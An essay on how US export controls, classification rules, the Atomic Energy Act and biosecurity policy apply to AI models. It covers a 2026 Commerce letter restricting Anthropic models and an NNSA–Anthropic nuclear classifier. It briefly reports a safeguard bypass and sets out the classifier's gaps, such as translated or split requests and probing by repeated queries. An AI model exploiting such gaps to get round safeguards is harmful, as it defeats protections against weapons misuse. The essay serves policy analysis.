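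The comparison needs a fixed starting point, though. Suppose each new model finds 5% more flaws than the one before. Its developer can always argue that the previous model was nearly as good, yet the tenth release after the first finds 63% more flaws than the first did. A rule that exempts whatever is already available may therefore never apply to anyone. Officials could avoid this by comparing every model with the tools that existed on a stated date, but they would then restrict some models for abilities that anyone can get elsewhere.

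The government could also have been worried about the safeguards rather than these particular answers. Only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so a gap in them could matter more than the same gap in a weaker model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass had worked only on probably harmless requests, which its classifiers also block as a precaution. It added that thousands of hours of testing before release had found no method that unlocked a wide range of cyber capabilities.

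The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report gave attackers little they didn't already have. It can't show whether a variation on the same method would have produced worse answers. Commerce never said publicly which of the two concerns it was acting on, so other developers could not tell what they would have to prevent.

### Whether access to a model is an export

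Rozenshtein distinguished three things Commerce might have been controlling: the weights, the dangerous answers, or any access to the running model. He considered the weights the best legal fit, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Dangerous answers might qualify as "technology", but Commerce's letter restricted access to the models as a whole. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also notes that the letter did not identify any controlled item for which they were necessary.

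That left access, which was the widest of the three and the hardest to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law was insufficient.

Commerce might answer that giving a foreign laboratory access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because the laboratory can copy the model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

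Lutnick's stated legal grounds raised further doubts. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers military-intelligence users in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein had thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

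No court has settled the matter. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to strike down the order. The company dropped the case once Commerce lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The August ruling reported in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) concerned a separate dispute about military procurement.

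### A number or a name

The two measures gave nearly opposite results for the same people.

| | 2025 rule | 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| How to tell whether a model is covered | Count its training operations | Read its name |
| Foreign customer asking questions online | No licence | Licence |
| Developer's permanent foreign employee | No licence if the company is based in the US or a listed ally | Licence |
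| Developer's next model | Covered if above the limit and not exempt | Needs another letter |

An export control that names a model leaves no room for argument about wording. A user without access can't get forbidden knowledge from the model by paraphrase, composition or inference. But the control covers only that model, so the same person can ask another. The control also blocks every harmless use. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product for hundreds of millions of people, and CEPA, a policy institute, argued that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems.

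A compute limit can apply to a model that nobody has built yet, and a developer can plan around it. But the 2025 version protected only the weights, so it would not have addressed the Amazon finding. The researchers got their results by asking questions, which the rule would have let any foreign customer do.

The government has turned to voluntary review before release for future models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that officials finalised the review framework in August without publishing it. The framework exempted open-weight models, though Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to include them. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau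 could instead publish the technical parameters that concern it in a temporary category of the control list, so that developers could check a model against them before releasing it.

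## Classified government information: paraphrase and compilation rules

Ordinary US classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, whereas export controls can cover information that a private company invented and has never shown to an official. Classification deals better than export controls with rewording and combining information, because its rules mention both.

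Those rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) reports that the Biden administration planned to revise the classification orders by the end of 2024, but the 2009 order is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, named that order as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026).

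### How officials classify information

An official can classify information only under four conditions. The official must have "original" authority, the power to decide for the first time that something is secret. The information must be owned by, produced by or for, or under the control of the US government. It must belong to one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence sources or scientific matters relating to national security. The official must also reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubts about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified.

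This combines an outcome-based definition with official marking. One person with authority and expertise predicts the harm, and everyone else follows the marking.

Most people who handle secrets therefore use a classification guide instead of making that prediction themselves. The guide lists which elements of a subject to mark, at what level and for how long. For example, a guide to a naval exercise might list the exercise's existence as unclassified, its dates as Confidential and the ships' routes as Secret. Agencies had more than 2,000 guides in use when President Obama signed the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

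Leaked information does not automatically lose its classification. Export rules generally treat technical information on an open website as published, but a stolen classified report stays classified even if newspapers have put it online. A language model trained on web text may have learned from such a report, and its developer can't rule this out by checking that the text was public.

### Rewording a secret

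Under the order, derivative classification means "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified, and giving the result the same markings as its source. If a Confidential report gives 1 May as the start of an exercise, then a Spanish translation, a calendar with that day circled and an email about "the May Day exercise" are also Confidential.

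A person who writes a new version of classified material does not need original classification authority, but must carry the source's markings forward. If the sources have different declassification dates, the new document keeps the latest one. Government contractors also make classification decisions when they paraphrase classified material, under rules published in the eCFR.

An agency that runs an AI model on its own secure computers can apply this rule to the model's summaries, provided it records which documents the model read. A company whose model learned from billions of web pages usually can't trace a sentence to its source. The definition still covers a paraphrase of a leaked report, but the company may be unable to tell that its model has produced one.

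The government's guidance on AI mostly concerns what employees type in. In a March 2026 notice, ISOO (2026) prohibits them from entering classified information into AI systems not accredited for it. It tells agencies to follow the existing rules but gives no specific instructions about what a model infers or compiles from unclassified material.

### Combining harmless items

Under the order's compilation clause, a collection of unclassified items "may be classified if the compiled information reveals an additional association or relationship". That relationship must meet the conditions for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

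Suppose a government keeps its emergency reserve of medicines at one of 200 ordinary depots and has classified the location to protect the reserve from thieves. Three separate, unclassified delivery schedules list the 40 depots that refrigerated lorries visit, the 30 that receive fuel for backup generators, and the 12 that receive blank medicine labels. Only Depot 41 is on all three, so a clerk who merges the schedules into one table reveals where the reserve is. The table can therefore be classified Secret even though each schedule is unclassified.

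The clerk doesn't need a new decision if a guide already classifies the depot's purpose as Secret. *Classification prohibitions and limitations* (eCFR) treats this as derivative classification. But if the table also shows something that no guide covers, such as deliveries falling because the reserve is running out, the clerk has to refer it to an official with original classification authority. A chatbot that combined the schedules for a customer would have nobody to ask before it answered.

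Classification experts have long disagreed about whether compilations should be secret at all. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, written under an earlier order, argued that they generally should not be. Quist, a classification officer at the US nuclear site Oak Ridge, objected mainly that anyone who can obtain the separate items can compile them too. If the compilation is secret, he argued, officials should classify at least one of the pieces needed to assemble it. In the example, they would classify the schedule for medicine labels.

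Quist also argued that an unclassified item causes no damage by definition, and that any number of zeros adds up to zero. This argument is weaker, because the harm from disclosures isn't additive. Even the most revealing schedule leaves 12 possible depots, but all three together leave only one.

The practical objection applies whenever outsiders can get the individual pieces. The Atomic Energy Commission followed the same reasoning in a 1959 bulletin that Quist quotes. A single shipping record might show only a trivial quantity, but enough records together would reveal an important total, so the Commission wanted enough of them classified to prevent anyone from calculating that total. The drawback is that ordinary staff lose access to routine records. If the label schedule is Secret, for example, the driver who delivers the labels needs a security clearance to read it.

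Quist made an exception for compilations to which an expert adds something, for example by selecting the reliable figures from a larger set. Officials can then classify the expert's contribution if it is sensitive. A model makes this kind of contribution when it works out which of twenty conflicting reports to trust, but not when it sorts a list alphabetically.

A 1982 court case shows how hard it is to protect a compilation while releasing its parts. A newspaper reporter had asked for readiness ratings for all 168 major US Army combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The trial judge ordered the release of all the ratings, noting that different people could otherwise request them one unit at a time. The appeals court reversed the order, relying on statements from Army generals. By then the Army had rewritten its regulation to make even a single unit's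 ratings Confidential, the remedy Quist recommended.

Combining information is also a risk inside government. Fortune (2026) describes the fear that someone could ask an AI system with access to secret files for the real names of all the intelligence sources in an area. Small companies now sell software that controls document retrieval for commercial models. It can keep a model away from files the user isn't allowed to read, but it can't by itself stop the model from finding a secret relationship between files the user is allowed to read.

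### Facts that someone works out independently

The order mostly does not cover inference. Suppose a journalist watches lorries from a public road, reads job advertisements for pharmacists and concludes that Depot 41 holds the medicines. The government did not own, produce or control that conclusion, so publishing it does not disclose classified information as the order defines it. The same is true if a chatbot reaches that conclusion from commercial satellite photographs.

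An official who confirmed the story would disclose a secret, because the government's knowledge of the depot's purpose remains classified. The same sentence can therefore be classified or not depending on its source, so a filter that checks only the wording can't apply the definition.

The rules are less clear when the chatbot starts from the government's own unclassified schedules, because its sources are government information but its conclusion arguably is not. Officials can mark a table that their own staff compile, but the order gives them no obvious way to mark one compiled by an outsider. The rules are also less clear for a company working under a government contract, because its results may count as information produced "for" the government. If a contractor or grant-holder produces something that seems to need classification, the order requires them to protect it and send it to the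 responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Nuclear weapons information, known as Restricted Data, comes under a separate law.

The order also forbids officials to classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". They can still classify basic government research that is clearly related to it. But the order doesn't cover a theorem that a university mathematician proves without government involvement, even if the theorem later helps someone break a code.

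### The mosaic argument

US agencies often defend secrecy by comparing intelligence work to assembling a mosaic, in which a foreign analyst fits together thousands of harmless facts until they show something important. An appeals court used this image in 1978, and agencies have relied on it to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, says the idea is uncontroversial as a description of how people learn things but controversial as a reason to withhold information or silence people.

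David Pozen, who wrote a study of the argument as a law student at Yale, told WNYC Studios in 2005 that it had a "limitless character". Any fact might become dangerous when combined with another, so an agency can use the argument to withhold almost anything. It is also hard to refute, because the supposed enemy is unknown and the other facts may be too. In Pozen's most serious example, the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the public after the September 11 attacks, without examining what each hearing might reveal.

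At the time, only one person requesting records had defeated the argument in court, a reporter who wanted statistics on how often the FBI used search warrants without immediately notifying the people searched. The judge did not believe the totals would help anyone evade the searches. As Pozen acknowledged, the government wins most national security cases anyway, so a single loss is less striking than it sounds.

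The compilation clause is narrower than the mosaic argument because an official has to identify a particular relationship and the damage that revealing it would cause. In the depot example, the official can point to three schedules and the conclusion they support together. An agency that relies on the mosaic argument might not state its conclusion. Sometimes it has a good reason, because explaining the conclusion to a judge in open court would reveal it to everyone else. But a judge who never learns the conclusion can't tell whether the withheld information would help someone reach it.

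Klein warned in 2024 that foreign governments could train models on leaked and declassified US documents and use them to guess the blacked-out words in other documents. The surrounding text gives clues to the meaning, and the size of the redaction shows roughly how long the missing text is. An analyst could discard the bad guesses and investigate the few promising ones. Klein reported no experiment that measured how often the guesses would be right, though models have improved greatly since then.

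That improvement also makes the mosaic argument even harder to limit. If officials must withhold whatever a future model might exploit, they can release almost nothing. Klein rejects a drastic cut in openness and suggests that agencies have models attack a document before releasing it. This would replace speculation about an unknown analyst with a test that officials can repeat. But a document that passes might not withstand the models of two years later, and officials can't take it back once it is public.

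### Guides that outsiders can't read

A developer that wants its chatbot to respect these boundaries needs to know where they are. The classification guides define them, but a detailed guide is often sensitive itself. If an entry classifies the purpose of Depot 41 as Secret, a thief who reads the guide learns which depot to investigate. Quist quoted an Energy Department rule on dividing up classified information but couldn't cite the guides that contained it, because all of them were either classified or restricted to official use.

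The government could share a guide with a few employees with security clearances, who could use it to build a classifier. But users would soon notice if the chatbot discussed 199 depots and refused to discuss one. To hide the secret, the classifier would have to block questions about many or all of the harmless depots too.

Officials could also train a classifier on examples. Klein reports that the State Department trained models on its reviewers' past decisions and used them to review more than 450,000 diplomatic cables for release. This works inside the department, which already holds the cables. An outside developer would need either the secret examples or the trained classifier. Anyone who could query the classifier without limit could gradually work out what it protects.

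Past decisions may also be wrong. ISOO reported in August 2026 that the panel for final appeals over secrecy had more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines. When the panel orders a declassification, agencies must update their guides. A classifier trained on the earlier decisions would keep blocking the information until someone retrained it.

### Proposals to classify AI research

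*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a scheme for classifying the methods used to build advanced AI. The scheme is modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which governs nuclear secrets. Congress would authorise agencies to classify certain kinds of AI research, including work done outside government, and anyone who published it would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information. Executive Order 13526 could not do this, because it doesn't cover research that a private company funds and keeps to itself.

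They base their case on the idea that better algorithms can be as important to dangerous AI as physics was to the atomic bomb. They cite the decision by physicists in the United States in 1940 not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and gave up on graphite. Secrecy delayed them only because they made that mistake. An AI laboratory that repeats a secret experiment correctly will get the same result, and capable models make such experiments quicker to run.

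The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher expect it to cover academic AI research and probably commercial research, although courts may protect commercial research less strongly. An order that forbids someone to publish is a "prior restraint", which US courts presume unconstitutional. The government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed in 1971, when it tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

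Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that the government could meet this standard for AI, because nobody had yet demonstrated destruction comparable to a nuclear weapon's. Newer models' ability to exploit software flaws would give the government more evidence of danger. But it would still have to connect that danger to a particular paper, and a paper on a training method may cause harm only after someone spends months and a lot of money using it. Mark and Scher think courts would be more likely to accept a licensing system for releasing models, with clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal.

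A classification scheme could also fail because it is too vague. Mark and Scher expect the specificity of the rules to affect whether courts uphold them, and AI research is hard to describe specifically. A rule against publishing "methods that make training much more efficient" might cover a faster way of multiplying large tables of numbers, which would also improve weather forecasts. A researcher who couldn't tell whether the rule applied would either risk punishment or not publish. Officials could name the forbidden methods exactly, but foreign laboratories could learn from a public list which methods to pursue. If officials put the list in a classified guide instead, most of the researchers bound by it would not be allowed to read it.

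## Nuclear weapons information that is secret from its creation

Under the ordinary classification rules, a journalist who works out a military secret from public facts doesn't disclose classified information, because the government never owned or controlled the conclusion. The Atomic Energy Act, the US law on nuclear secrets, instead defines secret information by its subject, so a fact can be secret from the moment a private person works it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

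*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of these controls, describes the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. Physicists had already found this hard to do. In 1940 L. A. Turner of Princeton withheld a paper that might have pointed German scientists towards a new bomb material. Shortly afterwards a journal printed a report by Berkeley scientists that contained a clue to the same idea, and Britain protested through its embassy. Withholding papers also revealed information, because a Soviet expert noticed how few American papers on the atomic nucleus were appearing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

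### A definition by subject

The Act calls the information it protects Restricted Data. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section covers "all data concerning" any of these subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material that officials add
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy

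The only exclusion is for data that officials have declassified or otherwise removed from the category. Unlike ordinary information, which is open until an official makes it secret, nuclear information is secret from the start and stays secret until an official releases it. A copy in a public library doesn't meet the exclusion, though it would usually exempt information from export controls. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the section that follows it, officials must from time to time release whatever they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

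A harmless version of the rule might cover "all data concerning the recipe for a certain cola, except what the ministry has released". This would include a French translation of the recipe, a recipe pieced together from the factory's delivery notes, and one that a chemist worked out at home by tasting the drink. The rule therefore covers paraphrase, composition and inference without mentioning them. It also covers a correct guess in a family cookbook, even though the cookbook's owner cannot know that the guess is correct.

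### How officials narrow the definition

Read literally, the Act would make much of the engineering of civilian power stations secret. The Energy Department's regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), narrow its scope. Officials presume that detailed weapon designs and the vulnerabilities of US weapons to sabotage are secret, and that basic science, civilian reactors (apart from enrichment technology) and information solely about health and safety are not.

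The department's classification director can classify new information within the definition only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the country's defence. The director considers whether the information would help another state or a terrorist group, whether the public would benefit from discussing it, and whether it is so widely known that classifying it would make the classification system less credible. A director with significant doubts can't classify it. Until the director decides, though, the information counts as secret.

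Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information from private sources, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but it need not reveal any details. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the idea that information is born secret. If a private discovery is secret from the start, the Secretary has nothing to decide, but if it becomes secret only when the Secretary signs, the discoverer is free to publish it until then. One possible interpretation is that a rediscovery of something the government already keeps secret is automatically Restricted Data and only a new invention requires the Secretary's decision, though the regulations don't explicitly make this distinction.

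Under these rules, a trained official can classify a document if two or more harmless facts in it, combined in a specific way, make a classified statement. A separate provision covers large collections, much like the compilation clause for ordinary secrets.

As with ordinary secrets, a leak doesn't declassify anything by itself, though officials may consider releasing information after a credible leak. People with access to Restricted Data must not comment on whether something in the open literature is secret or accurate, because confirming it could do more damage than the leak. An AI developer that asks a weapons scientist whether a chatbot's answer is right may therefore get no reply.

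In a rule published in May, the Department of Energy (2026) set the regulations to expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless it extends them, but the Act's definition has no expiry date.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known test of the Act began in late February 1979, when Howard Morland, a freelance writer on assignment for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to *AI “Born Secret”?*, an analysis by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and collected public information. He and the editors wanted to show that government secrecy was ineffective and kept the public out of an important debate.

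On 27 February the managing editor sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear, but the magazine refused and the government sued.

The government admitted that some of the information was already public, but argued that the article also contained a core of unpublished information and that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the material, that other countries had it or could get it, and that the predicted harm was conjecture.

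In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) granted the government a preliminary injunction in late March, which stopped publication until a full trial. The physicist Hans Bethe had stated under oath that the article's main design concepts were not in the public literature, and Warren reached the same conclusion from his own reading. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in asking the right questions and telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. As an example of what skill can add, he mentioned G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

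Judge Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. He then compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe press freedom, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This comparison would justify almost any restriction if the imagined harm were large enough, so the outcome depended heavily on whether the article made that harm more likely.

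Other people soon disclosed much the same material. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* recounts that physicists at Argonne, a government laboratory, told a senator in a letter which published sources revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter, and several more threatened to. When the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, his response was classified, and the defendants were not allowed to read it.

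The government then abandoned the case. According to the encyclopedia, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit vacated the injunction, while the court's own entry of 1 October, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), reads only "dismissed". Either way, the court did not rule on whether the Act could constitutionally stop a publication. The article appeared in the November issue.

The Argonne letter suggests that the information was easier to find than Warren believed. But the physicists who wrote it may have recognised the important passages because they already knew what to look for. An outsider with the same library might have taken much longer. A capable model could close that gap, since it can read the whole library and try many combinations.

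### A student's design and private inventions

Three years before the Morland case, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information. He wanted to show that the government should guard plutonium better, and argued that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could". According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute.

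The episode shows how the definition can apply to a student with no access to secrets, but not that the design would have worked, because nobody built the bomb. Classifying the paper did nothing to stop another student from doing the same work. Phillips's remedy, better protection for plutonium, would have worked against both students.

Phillips and Morland were trying to reproduce designs that governments already had, but the Act can also cover inventions that are new to everyone. The government used it to classify SILEX, a privately developed way of enriching uranium. The Federation of American Scientists first described SILEX as the only private invention ever classified under the Act, then published a correction. The Energy Department's classification director recalled at least one other case, involving a similar laser technology. A former director recalled that officials had also classified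 some of the fusion work of KMS Fusion, a private company, in the early 1970s.

Officials can classify an invention only if they hear about it. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, published a notice telling anyone working on isotope separation, which includes uranium enrichment, to report once they had demonstrated a process. Reporting is manageable for a company that has spent years and a great deal of money on equipment, but much harder for an AI developer whose model may produce a new idea in one of millions of conversations that no employee reads.

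### Whether an AI model can disclose Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson argue that a chatbot that gives instructions for building a nuclear weapon may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources. The Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could then subpoena the developer to examine the model's answers. Zhang and Henderson also suggest that if the public could retrieve such information from an open-weight model, the model's parameters might be secret from the moment training encoded the information. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret.

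The Act doesn't punish every disclosure, however. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets a maximum of life imprisonment for disclosing the data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and ten years for disclosing it with "reason to believe" that it will be used in that way. The government can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

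A developer is unlikely to intend either result, so the argument depends on "reason to believe". Zhang and Henderson note that Warren seemed to infer the magazine's reason to believe from the danger of the article itself. They think a court could do the same for a developer, especially one that has warned publicly about nuclear risks, as Anthropic did in October 2024. But the magazine's editors knew what they were about to print, and officials had told them twice that it would harm the country. A developer who has given a general warning doesn't know which answer will contain a secret or who will read it. The cases would be much more alike if officials had shown the developer that a particular model reliably revealed secrets and the developer released it anyway. A prosecutor would also have to prove "reason to believe" beyond reasonable doubt, while Warren only had to find that the government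 was likely to win.

Treating public warnings as evidence would put a company that tests its models and publishes the results at more legal risk than one that never tests them.

It is also unclear who communicates Restricted Data when a model outputs it. The offence applies to anyone who has "possession of, access to, control over" the data and passes it to another person. The Act's definition of a person includes companies and governments but not software, so the responsible party would have to be the developer, the user or someone in between. As under export law, the developer of a closed model is the most plausible candidate. But if the model derives a secret for the first time while answering a question, the developer did not have that information to pass on before then. A user who asks for the secret commits the separate offence of acquiring it only if they intend to injure the United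 States or help another country.

The publisher of an open-weight model, by contrast, distributes a file that a stranger later runs on a private computer to get an answer. The publisher has communicated the secret only if the file already contained it.

A narrower offence, in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, applies to current and former government employees, contractors and licensees, and several AI developers work for the government. It requires neither intent to harm the country nor reason to expect harm, but the person must "knowingly" communicate the data and must know, or have reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data. A company would rarely know this about an answer that a model wrote automatically.

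Whether weights contain information depends partly on how the model produces the answer. The Energy Department's regulations define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, which is broad enough to cover a model that has memorised a leaked report and can recite it. The Munich court took a similar view of memorised song lyrics. A model that has learned only general physics, and derives a design through long reasoning, is more like Phillips before the project began. It can produce the secret, but the Act covers "data", and Restricted Data doesn't include a student's education.

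Zhang and Henderson's test is whether the public can retrieve the information. It doesn't distinguish these cases, because a user gets the same answer from both models. They also suggest that only the responsible parameters might be secret, but nobody can reliably find and remove a single fact from a model, so in practice the government would have to restrict the whole file.

The Act may also limit what states can do. Zhang and Henderson think it could override the nuclear parts of state AI laws, because Congress may have reserved the regulation of nuclear secrets for the federal government. Their example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped create.

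### Free speech and knowledge that is already public

The constitutional objections to the Act remain largely untested. The injunction against *The Progressive* was a prior restraint, and Judge Warren believed it was the first of its kind in American history. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical and no specific statute had forbidden their publication. But a trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts. Mark and Scher treat the Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research, though no higher court has approved its most aggressive use.

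Warren found that the law was not vague or too broad "as applied to this case". That finding is easier to accept for an article about a bomb, whose authors had already heard from the department, than for a chatbot. A developer can recognise the subject of nuclear weapons but can't tell which facts about it officials have released, because some of the guides that list them are not public. To be safe, the developer would have to block much of the physics, history and arms control policy that people may lawfully discuss. Restricting a subject also restricts speech because of its content, which US courts allow only when the restriction is narrow and serves a compelling purpose.

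Secrecy also has little effect once information is public. The government could keep treating the hydrogen bomb article as secret after November 1979, but it could not retrieve the copies. Nor can anyone retrieve the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Zhang and Henderson see this as a reason to examine such models before release, and they ask the government for clear thresholds and a procedure that both small and large developers can use.

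They still end by doubting that restricting information is the right tool. Morland and Phillips worked without AI, and they suggest that if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps. A person with a correct design still needs material and equipment that are hard to obtain. Their doubt is strongest for basic designs that many people could derive, and weaker for the details that Warren worried about, which might save years of failed experiments for a government that already has material and equipment.

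### Turning the boundary into a classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after US nuclear weapons, has taken a more practical approach, working with Anthropic to have its experts test Claude models starting in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

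The two organisations then built a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, they had to do this without sharing the agency's secrets or the company's user conversations. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators that was safe to share with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build the classifier. Anthropic then generated artificial test prompts from the agency's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. They repeated this cycle to improve the classifier. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts.

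This means a developer doesn't need a secret classification guide, but the rule now covers suspicious conversations, which the indicators describe, instead of information, which the Act covers. A classifier built from the indicators could flag a user who asks for weapon designs in any wording. But it has no list of secrets to check answers against, so it could miss a secret that a model works out in a conversation that looks innocent.

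Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed as harmless ones that it had flagged. Axios later corrected the story.

The 96% accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, and the overall error rate was 3.8% while the miss rate was 5.2%, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). The share of real conversations that are harmful is far smaller. If it is 10 in 10,000, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

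The absence of false positives is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a test of 300 prompts would have included only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have roughly a one in eleven chance of flagging none of the 80.

The test shows that the classifier learned to apply the agency's distinctions to clear examples, but not whether the indicators cover every dangerous conversation, because the test prompts came from the same source as the indicators. Anthropic gave no separate results for translated requests, requests split across several conversations, or users trying to avoid detection.

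When it announced the results, Anthropic was already running the classifier on a portion of real conversations. Anthropic said the classifier performed well but gave no error rates, and its models have become much more capable since then. The classifier caught deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was active. It also wrongly flagged conversations about Middle East news, which people were discussing in connection with nuclear weapons at the time. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

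The Energy Department uses a similar two-step process for paper records. Its *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* helps people spot nuclear secrets in unmarked documents. The department calls the list "an awareness tool" and not a classification guide, so a matching word is a reason to send the document to a trained reviewer. The reviewer decides whether it contains a secret.

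## Risky biology research: from lists of pathogens to lists of outcomes

For years, US officials identified risky biology research in two steps, much as the Energy Department finds nuclear secrets in unmarked documents. They first checked whether a project involved anything on a short list of pathogens and toxins. If it did, a reviewer judged what the experiment might produce. In July 2026 the government dropped that list but kept a list of outcomes. It also banned federal funding for work that earlier policies had sent for review.

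These policies restrict experiments more directly than knowledge. Most of the research is unclassified, and the government enforces the rules mainly by withholding grants. But officials have always worried about what readers could do with the results, as well as about laboratory accidents. They define "dual-use research of concern" as work that can reasonably be expected to provide knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or national security.

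### Fifteen agents and seven effects

That definition comes from *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), which required federal agencies to look for projects that met two conditions. The project had to involve one of 15 listed agents, such as Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium. It also had to produce, aim to produce or be reasonably expected to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful or changing which species it infects.

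Reviewers then decided whether the project met the full definition of dual-use research of concern and weighed its risks against its benefits. They could change the experiment, ask the researchers to leave details out of a paper, or classify the work. If nothing else reduced the risk enough, they could end the funding.

In 2014 a second policy gave universities and other research institutions a similar duty. *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), from the White House science office (OSTP), describes 18 public comments from 2013 on whether to widen the policy's proposed scope. Eleven favoured keeping or narrowing it, and seven favoured widening it. One commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any project with one of the seven effects. The office kept the list because many institutions had never done such reviews. It also exempted weakened forms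 of the agents.

Because of the list, reviewers had to assess only projects on the 15 agents, instead of every biology project the government funded. The Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research* reported that the government had checked a few hundred of these projects and found that only a handful needed special attention.

But a project on an unlisted microbe did not need review, even if it had the same effect. The U.S. Government's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) partly addressed this by describing a class of microbes instead of naming them. It recommended that agencies review projects that would create, transfer or use "enhanced pathogens of pandemic potential".

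### The 2024 policy and the order to replace it

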